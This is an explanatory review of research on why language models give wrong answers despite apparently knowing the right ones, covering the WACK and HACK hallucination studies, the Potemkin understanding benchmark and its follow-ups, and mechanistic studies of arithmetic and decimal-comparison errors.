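A model may answer the same question correctly in one conversation and wrongly in another because the surrounding text differs. When Llama-3.1-8B saw three sample questions with their answers, followed by "What is the national animal of Greenland?", it answered "Polar bear". When the prompt began with a request for truthful and accurate responses, it answered "Arctic fox". The model can evidently produce the right answer, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the wrong one.

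Adi Simhi of the Technion in Israel and several colleagues studied such errors in three papers. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) introduced WACK (Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge), a procedure for finding them. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) examined how certain models are when they make them. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) combined knowledge and certainty into one scheme. All three papers mainly used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

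### Six answers to a neutral prompt

The procedure first identifies which questions from two general-knowledge benchmarks, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a particular model can answer. The model is given three sample questions with answers and then answers the test question six times, once by greedy decoding and five times by sampling at temperature 0.5. An answer counts as right only if it matches the answer key exactly. The researchers treat the model as knowing the answer if all six attempts are right and as not knowing it if none are, and they set aside the remaining questions.

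Few questions get a mix of right and wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B got 66% of the TriviaQA questions right all six times, 31% wrong all six times, and the other 3% right only some of the time. On Natural Questions, it got 31% right every time and 64% wrong every time. The labels were also fairly stable. When Simhi and colleagues varied the temperature, the number and length of the answers, and the sample questions, different versions of the test agreed on over 92% of questions on average. Removing the sample questions lowered agreement to about 80%.

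The low temperature makes the two groups look more distinct than they are. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and one wrong answer 20%. At temperature 0.5, the right answer's probability rises to 94%, so the model has a 74% chance of getting all six answers right. If the probabilities are reversed, it has a 74% chance of getting all six wrong, and the procedure classifies it as lacking the knowledge.

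### Known questions in altered prompts

The researchers then ask the known questions again, with a new introduction and only one sample question. The model answers each question once, using greedy decoding, and the researchers count a wrong answer as an error despite knowledge.

The "truthful" introductions ask for accuracy. The "persona" ones imitate different people asking for help with hard questions. In the "Alice-Bob" introduction, which contains typos, a weaker student needs only half marks to pass a test. The "realistic" ones resemble ordinary requests, and human annotators rated them neutral. The 2024 paper also tried three sample questions with false answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H.

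The table shows the percentage of known questions that each model then got wrong, first on TriviaQA and then on Natural Questions.

| Setting | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 3.7 / 7.1 | 5.2 / 10.6 | 4.9 / 9.2 |
| Truthful | 4.0 / 8.2 | 5.3 / 11.9 | 4.9 / 9.7 |
| Persona | 4.1 / 9.0 | 4.9 / 12.6 | 5.9 / 12.5 |
| Alice-Bob | 4.2 / 9.0 | 6.2 / 13.9 | 6.4 / 12.3 |
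| False sample answers | 15.9 / 23.5 | 10.6 / 15.7 | 18.3 / 21.8 |

The first four settings produced similar rates, although one includes a request for accuracy and another a hint that a mediocre effort will do. In all four, the model sees one sample question instead of three, which may cause some of the errors. Asking the known questions with one sample question and no introduction would show how many errors this change causes.

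False sample answers raised the rates to between 11% and 24%. After three wrong answers, a model may simply continue the pattern.

Exact matching can also count a right answer as wrong. Simhi and colleagues checked 40 of the answers marked wrong by hand and found one that was essentially right. The problem was worse in models tuned to follow instructions, which word their answers more freely. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, filters for synonyms, near matches and missing answers removed 10–45% of the apparent errors, though the filters were deliberately harsh.

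Different models make most of these errors on different questions. Simhi and colleagues took the questions that both models in a pair could answer and scored the overlap between their errors from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The scores were 0.09 to 0.16. Such a score is usually the number of questions both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. The paper describes dividing by all the questions both models could answer, but the scores look too high for that. Under the usual definition, if the two models make equally many errors, a score of 0.16 means that 28% of one model's errors recur in the other. Two models that each got a random 10% of the questions wrong would score about 0.05, so the overlap is small but probably not just chance.

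### Steering as a check on stored knowledge

Steering gives the model no new facts, so Simhi and colleagues argue that if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model must already have had the knowledge. They therefore expected steering to correct many of the errors a model makes when it knows the answer, and few of those it makes when it doesn't.

They averaged the model's activations over a set of right answers ($F$) and a set of wrong ones ($H$). While the model answered a new question, they shifted its activations $E$ along the difference:

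$$E' = E + \alpha(F - H),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. They applied this to 48 attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between positions in the text, choosing those whose activations best separated right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13–21% of errors made despite knowledge and 5–7% of errors on questions the model had never got right. The first figure was higher for every model and setting.

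The 2024 paper found a similar gap with a simpler remedy, an added instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". The instruction corrected 9–51% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, but at most 3.2% of other errors.

These results support the sorting, but they don't show that there are two separate kinds of error. Suppose steering triples the odds of the right answer against the wrong one. A right answer that starts at a probability of 30% rises to 56% and becomes the more likely answer. One that starts at 5% rises to only 14%, so the wrong answer remains more likely. Questions that a model answered correctly six times with the neutral prompt probably start with a higher probability of the right answer, so steering would correct more of them even if knowledge were only a matter of degree.

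Steering also failed on about four-fifths of the errors made despite knowledge, although the model answers all of those questions correctly with the neutral prompt. It corrected 5–7% of the errors in the other group, which suggests that the model has stored the answers to some questions on which it scored zero. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that Gekhman and others had earlier found models encoding facts that they consistently failed to state.

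### Four categories of error

HACK adds a measure of certainty, which gives four categories.

| | Model is certain | Model is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Doesn't know it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

"Certain" here refers to the model's probabilities, not its wording, so a model can state an "informed hedging" answer without any sign of doubt.

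Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy, which is low when sampled answers agree in meaning. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that left the fewest wrong answers above it and right answers below it, combined. Suppose four wrong answers have certainties of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and four right answers have 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95. A cut-off of 0.45 puts only the wrong answer at 0.9 on the wrong side, so a quarter of the wrong answers count as certain.

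A cut-off chosen this way can be low. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the cut-off for Mistral's first-token probability was 0.5 in one setting, so a wrong answer with a probability of 51% could count as certain. About 20% of Mistral's errors were above this cut-off. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of certainty.

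Of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, they made 9–43% with certainty, depending on the model, benchmark and measure of certainty. For Mistral, measured by first-token probability, the share was 17.6% on TriviaQA and 39.6% on Natural Questions. Multiplying these shares by the error rates in the realistic setting shows that Mistral was certain and wrong on roughly 0.9% of the questions it knew in TriviaQA and 3.6% of those it knew in Natural Questions.

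These certain errors fall on the same questions in different prompt settings more often than chance would predict, so they are not just noise. Simhi and colleagues compared the Alice-Bob setting with one in which a child asks for help with a school project. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the certain errors in the two settings had an overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.05 for random sets of its errors of the same size. The overlap counts only shared questions, so it doesn't show that the model gave the same wrong answer both times.

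### Why general methods miss the certain errors

Many methods for reducing errors have the model decline to answer when it seems unsure. To test these methods on confident errors, Simhi and colleagues introduced the CM-Score. It considers only confident errors on questions the model has the knowledge to answer, and measures the share of them that a method prevents. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on such questions, 25 of them confidently. A method that prevents all 75 uncertain errors and five of the confident ones prevents 80% of the errors overall, but its CM-Score is only 0.2.

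Methods based on certainty did well on ordinary measures but much worse on the CM-Score. This is partly by definition, because the score counts only errors the model appears certain about, and these methods accept answers that appear certain. The two methods that only changed the prompt, one of which asked the model to reflect on its answer, had the lowest CM-Scores. Probes, which use the model's activations, did almost as well on high-certainty errors as on errors in general. Training a probe on extra examples of high-certainty errors improved on the other methods by another 1–5%, but many of these errors still got through.

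### Two wrong answers with the same label

The six-answer test records how many answers are right but ignores whether the wrong ones agree. Suppose a model answers two questions as follows. (The first three birthdays are DeepSeek-V3's real replies, and the rest of the answers are invented.)

| Question | Correct answer | Six answers | Right | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many days did February have in 1900? | 28 | 29, 29, 29, 29, 29, 29 | 0 | Lacks knowledge |
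| When is Adam Kalai's birthday? | A date in autumn | 3 July, 15 June, 1 January, 8 May, 22 March, 15 June | 0 | Lacks knowledge |

The model applies the faulty leap-year rule to February and only guesses the birthday, but the test gives both errors the same label. The test also counts some right answers as knowledge when the model reached them by the same faulty rule. Asked about February 2000, for example, the model would correctly answer 29 all six times.

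Certainty would separate these two errors. The February answer would count as an "uninformed guess" and the birthday as "informed hedging". But "uninformed guess" is a misleading name for a rule that the model applies consistently, and the category also includes answers that a model confidently makes up. Simhi and colleagues mention both memorised falsehoods and confident inventions as possible causes. They measure certainty only for errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* leaves cases in which a model is certain of a false answer to future work.

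That omission matters because most errors fall in the undivided group. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, that group contains the 7,356 questions it got wrong all six times. In the realistic setting, the model gave wrong answers to about 825 questions it knew the answers to, so the undivided group is about nine times as large. On Natural Questions, it is about 20 times as large.

An evaluator could divide this group without new data by checking how often the six wrong answers agree. The collision index, the chance that two wrong answers match, is 1 for February and 0.07 for the birthday. Supplying the missing fact may be enough when the answers vary widely, but when they agree, the evaluator should look for a false belief or rule that competes with the truth.

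Six matching answers at temperature 0.5 are weak evidence of a fixed belief. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1 would usually appear all six times, which is a reason to prefer the stricter test for self-consistent errors. An evaluator also can't tell from agreement alone whether the model is applying a rule or making a default guess, so they would still have to ask related questions.

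*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai et al., 2026) similarly divides the errors of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It calls an error "wrong knowledge" if the model settles on a false association or calculation, and "knowledge deficit" if the model's answers are spread out. The other two categories cover errors in which the model has the knowledge but the prompt distracts it, and errors in which its reasoning is unstable.

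| Share of errors | TriviaQA | ScientistQA (which of two scientists fits?) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | 47.6% | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Knowledge deficit | 37.4% | 43.0% | 21.0% |
| Distracted by the prompt | 11.2% | 34.7% | 47.1% |
| Unstable reasoning | 2.4% | 15.3% | 20.0% |

On TriviaQA, wrong knowledge was more common than missing knowledge, and HACK would probably label most cases of both as a lack of knowledge. Tong and colleagues used different sorting rules for each benchmark, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.

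They expected wrong knowledge to need different detectors, because measures of uncertainty would miss it but comparison with outside evidence would catch it. Semantic entropy, an uncertainty measure, did fairly poorly on TriviaQA, ranking a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 71% of the time. The better of two evidence-based methods scored 82%. But their own detector did best, at 95%. It removes influential words from the question and checks how the model's preference changes. They had designed it for distraction, which accounts for only 11% of TriviaQA errors, so their categories don't fully explain which detectors work.

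### Does six out of six amount to knowledge?

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model possesses a piece of knowledge, so they test whether the knowledge is accessible instead. They took questions that a model got wrong, reworded each one without adding hints, and varied the instructions and sampling settings. They counted the knowledge as accessible if any version produced the right answer.

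With ten rewordings, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B eventually gave the right answer to 62% of the questions they had first got wrong. On 36%, they never gave the right answer or expressed doubt, and on the other 2%, they expressed doubt at least once but never gave the right answer. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know", the share with neither a right answer nor doubt fell from 36% to 4%, so the models would express doubt about most of these questions if invited to.

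The remaining 4% are a good place to look for misconceptions. On average, seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of these errors. But like HACK, this scheme doesn't require the wrong answers to be the same, so it groups a model that confidently gives a different false name each time with one that always gives the same false name.

One success in many attempts is also a very generous standard. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time has a 40% chance of at least one right answer in ten independent attempts. Among the questions that counted as accessible, Gemma answered a median of only 17% of rewordings correctly, and Llama 13%. Kim, Gal and colleagues note that trying more rewordings can only shrink the group of questions a model never gets right, so the size of that group is an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge.

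HACK's standard is much stricter about repetition, but all six answers respond to the same wording. A model that names the polar bear six times might still fail if asked which country has the polar bear as its national animal. Calderon and colleagues, who required success on questions in both directions, would not count the fact as known. Six right answers show that a model reliably answers one question in one kind of prompt, but knowledge in the ordinary sense should also support answers to related questions.

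### Larger and newer models

Simhi and colleagues repeated the certainty measurements on Gemma-2-27B and found that its errors were about as certain as those of the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so. Gemma-2-27B is still small by current standards, but Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are much stronger, also fail to use some of the knowledge they have stored.

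*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) includes a more direct test of errors made despite knowledge, on a Claude model it calls "Claude-low". Each question asked the model to choose between two scientists. For each one, two separate questions checked whether the model knew the facts that ruled one scientist out and left the other in. Claude-low answered both checks correctly for 76% of the questions, but it still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These wrong choices made up 61% of all its errors.

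Those figures imply an error rate of about 40% when the model failed at least one check, so errors were roughly half as common, but not absent, when it could recall the facts. These results are only loosely comparable with HACK's, because choosing a scientist requires the model to combine two facts, and some of the errors may be failures of reasoning. Llama had only to recall one fact about Greenland.

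## The Potemkin benchmark: concepts defined correctly and applied wrongly

People who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually use it. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. But when it was asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When questioned further, it acknowledged that the two words don't rhyme.

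Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call such failures potemkins, after the Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them. They argue that no person would give this combination of answers, so exams designed for people may overstate what language models understand.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function $f: X \to \{0,1\}$ that classifies each text in $X$, the set of relevant texts, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$. Nobody can check a person's interpretation on every text, but the researchers argue that exams still work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, structured ways. In their example, a person who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will write haikus that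 are all wrong in the same way.

To extend the example, suppose people hold only four views of what a haiku is. The table shows which poems each view accepts.

| Syllables per line | 5-7-5 (correct) | 5-8-5 | Any three lines | Three lines, 17 syllables in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5-8-5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6-6-5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Only someone with the correct view rejects both the 5-8-5 poem and the 6-6-5 poem, and neither poem is enough to identify that view by itself. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a minimal set of questions a keystone. If a person's interpretation $f$ belongs to the set of human interpretations $F_h$ and matches $f^*$ on every question in the keystone, then $f = f^*$.

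The guarantee extends to language models only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. A model might correctly reject both of those poems but also wrongly reject every haiku about cats. It would pass the keystone without having the correct interpretation, and each haiku it rejected would be a potemkin.

### Defining a concept and using it

The benchmark uses a correct definition as the keystone. It covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct.

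The models then had to classify examples as true or false instances of each concept, generate new examples under constraints (such as writing about friendship, with dialogue and the word "gravity"), and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit it. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong for concepts it has defined correctly.

For classification, the rate is rescaled. A model that guesses at random on a yes/no question is wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the share of wrong answers to make a rate of 1 correspond to chance. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The models therefore got about 27% of the classifications wrong, but 40% of the other tasks, where no doubling applies. (In the conference version, Mancoridis and colleagues print 0.44 for classification, but the seven models' rates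 average 0.55.)

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes them harder to read. The post halves all three columns to undo it, which understates the failures on generating and editing. For instance, Gemini 2.0's rate of 1.00 for generating game-theory examples means it failed every time, but halving reduces the rate to 0.50.

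The results differ greatly by subject. These figures are simple averages over the seven models, with classification rates converted back to shares of wrong answers.

| Subject | Classifying: wrong | Generating: wrong | Editing: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Some of these errors may have little to do with the concept. A game-theory task could ask for a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain without someone else losing). A model could understand Pareto optimality and still fail to build such a table. For the psychological biases, the models classified 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts had labelled the posts by majority vote, but whether a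 stranger's post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion.

One correct definition may also be too weak a test of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore ran a simulation that also required up to four correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 19% with the definition alone to 40% with four classifications. But this standard is demanding, because a model with an independent 91% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 39% of the time.

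### Does a model agree with itself?

A model might misapply a concept because its version of the concept is consistent but wrong, or because it has several conflicting versions. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to generate five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, each model then judged whether its own examples were instances of the concept. The incoherence score is the share of cases in which the judgement didn't match what the model had been asked to generate, again doubled so that 1 corresponds to chance.

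The paper also describes an automated test that doesn't need human labels. A model that answers an MMLU question correctly has to write five related questions and answer them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades the answers, and each original answer it marks wrong or altered answer it marks correct counts as a potemkin.

| Model | Incoherence | Automated potemkin rate |
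|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| All nine models | 0.22 | 0.62 |

The scores are doubled, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on the incoherence test and gave unexpected grades 31% of the time on the automated test.

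Mancoridis and colleagues describe the automated rate as a lower bound, because it misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake. In one of their examples, a Claude model was asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong. A misunderstanding can therefore appear in either the answer or the grading.

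But a disagreement can also occur because the model wrote an ambiguous question or failed to make the altered answer wrong. The keystone here is also weak, since a person guessing on a four-option MMLU question will be right a quarter of the time. The rate is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if such cases are rare.

The two measures also rank the models very differently. The LessWrong post notes, without explaining why, that reasoning models were much more coherent than others but had similar automated rates. This may be because a model tends to generate clear examples when asked for an instance of a concept, while grading a subtle error is harder. A low incoherence score would then show only that the model handles easy cases consistently.

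### Neither a gap nor a single faulty rule

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures come from conflicting ideas of a concept as well as wrong ones. The conflicts make these failures hard to record in the pupil models that tutoring researchers use. An overlay model has to mark "rhyme" as either present or absent, and GPT-4o's answers are evidence for both. The evaluator could list "defining rhyme" and "writing rhymes" as separate skills and mark only the second as absent, but still couldn't predict from that record that GPT-4o would write "soft".

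A bug library could predict that word if it contained a rule such as "words that end in the same consonant rhyme". But a model that applied this rule everywhere would also classify "out" and "soft" as a rhyme when asked. The evaluator would need one rule for writing rhymes and another for judging them. The framework has a similar difficulty, because an interpretation is a function that gives each text one verdict. A model that produces a pair of words as a rhyme and then classifies them as not rhyming doesn't have a single interpretation, right or wrong.

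This description fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicted themselves in almost a third of cases. It fits DeepSeek-R1 much less well, because R1 contradicted itself in only 2% of cases but still got about 24% of the classifications wrong. On psychological biases, R1 never contradicted itself, yet its answers differed from the experts' labels 41% of the time. Those errors could come from a stable but wrong concept of the biases, from unclear cases, or from questionable labels. To find out, an evaluator would have to check whether R1 errs in a consistent direction, for example by labelling any post that expresses worry as catastrophising.

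All three measures can miss an ordinary misconception. A model that consistently treated haikus as poems with a 5-8-5 syllable pattern would define them wrongly, so its later errors wouldn't count towards the potemkin rate. It would write 5-8-5 poems and classify them as haikus, giving it an incoherence score of zero. In the automated test, it would mark its own wrong answers as correct. The measures also don't record confidence, so hesitant and confident misclassifications count the same.

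### Are human misunderstandings so orderly?

The claim that potemkins are foreign to people assumes that human misunderstandings are few and structured, which education researchers have long disputed. In the early 1980s the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that many people hold a coherent but mistaken theory of motion, in which a push gives an object an internal impetus that keeps it moving until the impetus runs out. Someone with such a theory should make predictable errors across many problems, much like the person who believes haikus follow a 5-8-5 pattern.

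Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, proposed instead that beginners have "knowledge in pieces", many small intuitions such as "more effort gives more result". Different situations trigger different intuitions. On this account, a student might expect a ball leaving a curved tube to keep curving, but expect water leaving a coiled hose to go straight. In *Misconceptions Reconceived* (1993), Smith, diSessa and Roschelle criticised the view that teachers should find misconceptions and replace them. They argued that beginners' ideas are often useful in some contexts, and that people become experts by refining and reorganising those ideas.

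The disagreement continues in computing education, where *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (2026) challenges a definition that requires misconceptions to be stable and systematically repeated. It argues that beginning programmers have little prior knowledge, so their misconceptions may be fragile attempts to make sense of a program. A student can also hold several ideas about the same concept at once, some correct and some not. Pupils' subtraction bugs can change from one day to the next, which is another reason to doubt that human errors are always stable.

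If diSessa is right, $F_h$ is much larger than Mancoridis and colleagues suppose, and a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. Testers would need questions from many contexts to establish that someone understands a concept. A student who can define a haiku but misjudges some poems would be at an ordinary stage of learning. The LessWrong post similarly objects, from everyday experience, that students memorise definitions they can't apply, while other people can give examples of a concept they can't define.

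The benchmark doesn't include a human comparison, which would help to settle this. Mancoridis and colleagues instead give examples of failures that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. The LessWrong post's author also doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly. The models' error rates hold whichever theory of human learning is right, but it remains unproven that people who can define these concepts wouldn't make similar errors.

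### Tests on newer models

No published study appears to have rerun the original benchmark on models from 2026, but three studies have tested newer models in related ways.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested five models on 4,618 definitions from an international standard and subtly falsified versions of them. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were better at spotting false definitions than at accepting correct ones. Most tended to look for faults or invent them, though Opus 4.6 was often too lenient. A model that tends to answer "no" can therefore make wrong classifications without misunderstanding the concept. The published prompt has a slot for the definition but none for the term, so the models may also have had to judge some definitions without knowing which term was being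 defined.

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) extended the idea to ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs, then applies it to a new grid. They tested five models on 400 public puzzles. The models had to solve each puzzle, write the rule as a program, classify five pairs of grids, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair and work backwards from an output to an input.

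| Model | Solved the puzzle | Passed all five other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% |

Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each of five independent tasks 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time. To allow for this, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different tasks, compared with 20.2% when given the same kind of task five times. So repeating one kind of task would probably have exposed most of the failures found by varying the tasks.

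They also report that when a model's program was correct but its answer on another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. This is weaker evidence of incoherence than it sounds, because a correct program will nearly always conflict with a wrong answer.

A further experiment tested GPT-5.4 on ten new versions of the same 20 puzzles. The model failed at least one version of 15 puzzles, but its original programs passed or failed exactly as before, even on up to 10,000 extra grids. It had written down the right rule and usually, but not always, applied it. This looks more like an unstable answer than a fixed wrong rule, although the new grids may also have been harder.

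*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested for self-contradiction again, using 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Its scale runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, the reverse of the 2025 scale. The models averaged 0.89 when judging examples they had meant to be valid and 0.67 when judging those they had meant to be invalid. This equals an average incoherence of 0.22, the same as in 2025, though the concepts and prompts were different. Scores varied widely between models. GPT-5 scored 0.96 and 0.91, while Mistral Large scored 0.64 and −0.44, the second of which is worse than chance.

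In another test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then had to answer it. GPT-5 scored 0.79, but the newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.13.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared consistency with errors in medicine, using model answers that doctors had confirmed were wrong. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their benchmark scores. With only ten models, other differences between them could explain the pattern. But a stable misconception would produce the same pattern, because a model that applies the same wrong idea when it answers and when it checks its answer won't catch the error.

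## Inside the model: arithmetic mistakes traced to their mechanism

A model's answers may suggest that it is applying a faulty rule, but they can't show how it computes them. Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to trace the computation. Arithmetic suits this work because every sum has a known answer and it is clear which sums are hardest.

### A small network that adds from left to right

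Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to add two five-digit numbers. Theirs had one layer instead of dozens. The network writes its answer from left to right, so it has to give the leading digit first, whereas a pupil adds the units first and passes carries to the left.

To find the model's method, they looked at which digits each of its three attention heads used, then disabled the heads one at a time by replacing each one's output with its average. One head adds the two digits in the current column. When they disabled it, the probability of the right digit on sums without carries fell from about 95% to 2–3% (converted from the average losses they report). Disabling either of the other heads made little difference to these sums.

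They concluded that the network works out each digit of the answer from three columns:

1. It adds the two digits in the current column and keeps the last digit of the result.
2. It checks whether the next column to the right totals 10 or more, exactly 9, or less.
3. It checks whether the column after that totals 10 or more.

It then adds 1 if the next column makes a carry by itself, or if that column totals 9 and the one after it makes a carry.

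This works for 45 + 55 = 100. The hundreds column is empty, the tens total 9 and the units total 10, so the network writes 1 in the hundreds. The procedure fails for 445 + 555 = 1000 because the network uses only the hundreds and tens columns to get the thousands digit. Both total 9, so neither produces a carry by itself. The carry starts in the units column, which the network doesn't use for this digit, so the procedure gives 0000.

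The procedure should therefore fail on sums in which a carry has to pass through two or more columns in a row that total 9. In random five-digit sums, each column has a 10% chance of totaling 9 and a 45% chance of making its own carry. The carry can start in any of three columns, so about 1.35% of sums (3 × 0.45 × 0.1²) should fail. Quirke and Barez found that the network had high loss on such sums. A second network, trained from a different random start, had the same weakness.

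A bug in BUGGY's sense must also predict the digits of the wrong answer, and the evidence for that is less clear. For 555 + 446 (correctly 1001), the three-column procedure gives 0001, but *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) gives the one-layer network's answer as 0901. A simpler procedure that checks only one column to the right would produce 0901, but it would also get 45 + 55 wrong and fail on about 17% of random five-digit sums. The later paper puts the network's accuracy at 99%, which fits the three-column procedure much better if the figure refers to random sums.

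High loss means only that the network gave the right digit a low probability. The network may have put nearly all of its probability on one wrong digit or spread it over several digits.

### Networks that handle long carries

Quirke and colleagues then trained networks with two or three layers and gave them extra examples of long carries. These networks label each column "carry" if it totals 10 or more, "no carry" if it totals 8 or less, and "uncertain" if it totals 9. Starting from the left, they find the first label that isn't "uncertain". For 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens are uncertain and the units make a carry, so the thousands digit is 1.

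Researchers trained 46 networks to add, subtract or do both, and 29 of them made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. Of those 29, 27 could add, and an automated search found the same basic structure in all 27.

Extra examples made the one-layer network learn faster but did not lower its final loss. Adding a second layer with three heads lowered it. Retraining on correct answers may therefore fail to remove a faulty procedure if the network is too small to carry out the right one.

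Quirke and colleagues make no claim about large language models, which seem to add differently. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway produced an estimate near 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described adding the units and carrying the 1, so an evaluator can't rely on a model's own description to learn which rule it applies.

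### Is 9.11 larger than 9.8?

Language models are known for claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied this mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reported that it depends on the format of the prompt. The model answered correctly when only the word "Answer" followed the question. It answered wrongly when the prompt labelled the question "Q" and the answer "A", and it was nearly always wrong when the question was in the model's own chat format.

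Sandoval recorded the output of the attention heads in layer 10 of 32 while the model processed the working prompt. Inserting that output while the model processed the failing prompt made it give the right answer. The reverse swap made it give the wrong answer to the working prompt. Swaps in layers 9 and 11 didn't help, and replacing a whole layer's activations produced gibberish.

A transplant is stronger evidence than a probe because it changes the answer. But it doesn't show that layer 10 contains a faulty rule for decimals, because the transplant may carry over only information about the working format.

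The study also has serious weaknesses. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but at temperature zero these trials repeat one computation on one question. The main text and the appendix contradict each other on whether the Q-and-A prompt works. Sandoval writes in one passage that the repair needs all 32 heads, and in others that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads are enough. Testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each, as the paper describes, would take about 6.6 million runs, which is hard to reconcile with the reported four to five hours of computing.

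The most informative result comes from a small test on other numbers. An obvious candidate for the faulty rule is comparing the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, which makes 9.11 larger than 9.8 because 11 is more than 8. This rule gives the wrong answer for all five pairs Sandoval tried.

| Pair | Larger number | Whole-number rule picks | Model's answer in Q-and-A format | Transplant |
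|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | Wrong | Corrects it |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.7 | 8.12 | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.85 | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.4 | 3.25 | Right | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.9 | 10.11 | Wrong | Doesn't correct it |

The model made only two of the five predicted errors, so it wasn't applying the whole-number rule consistently even in the failing format. Both failures involve a number ending in ".11". Sandoval also describes a rival explanation from the developers of Monitor, a tool for inspecting neurons. They found that neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8, were active on this question. Suppressing those neurons reduced the error rate by 21%. An association with particular digits would fit the table better than a general rule about decimals, but two failures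 are too few to establish it.

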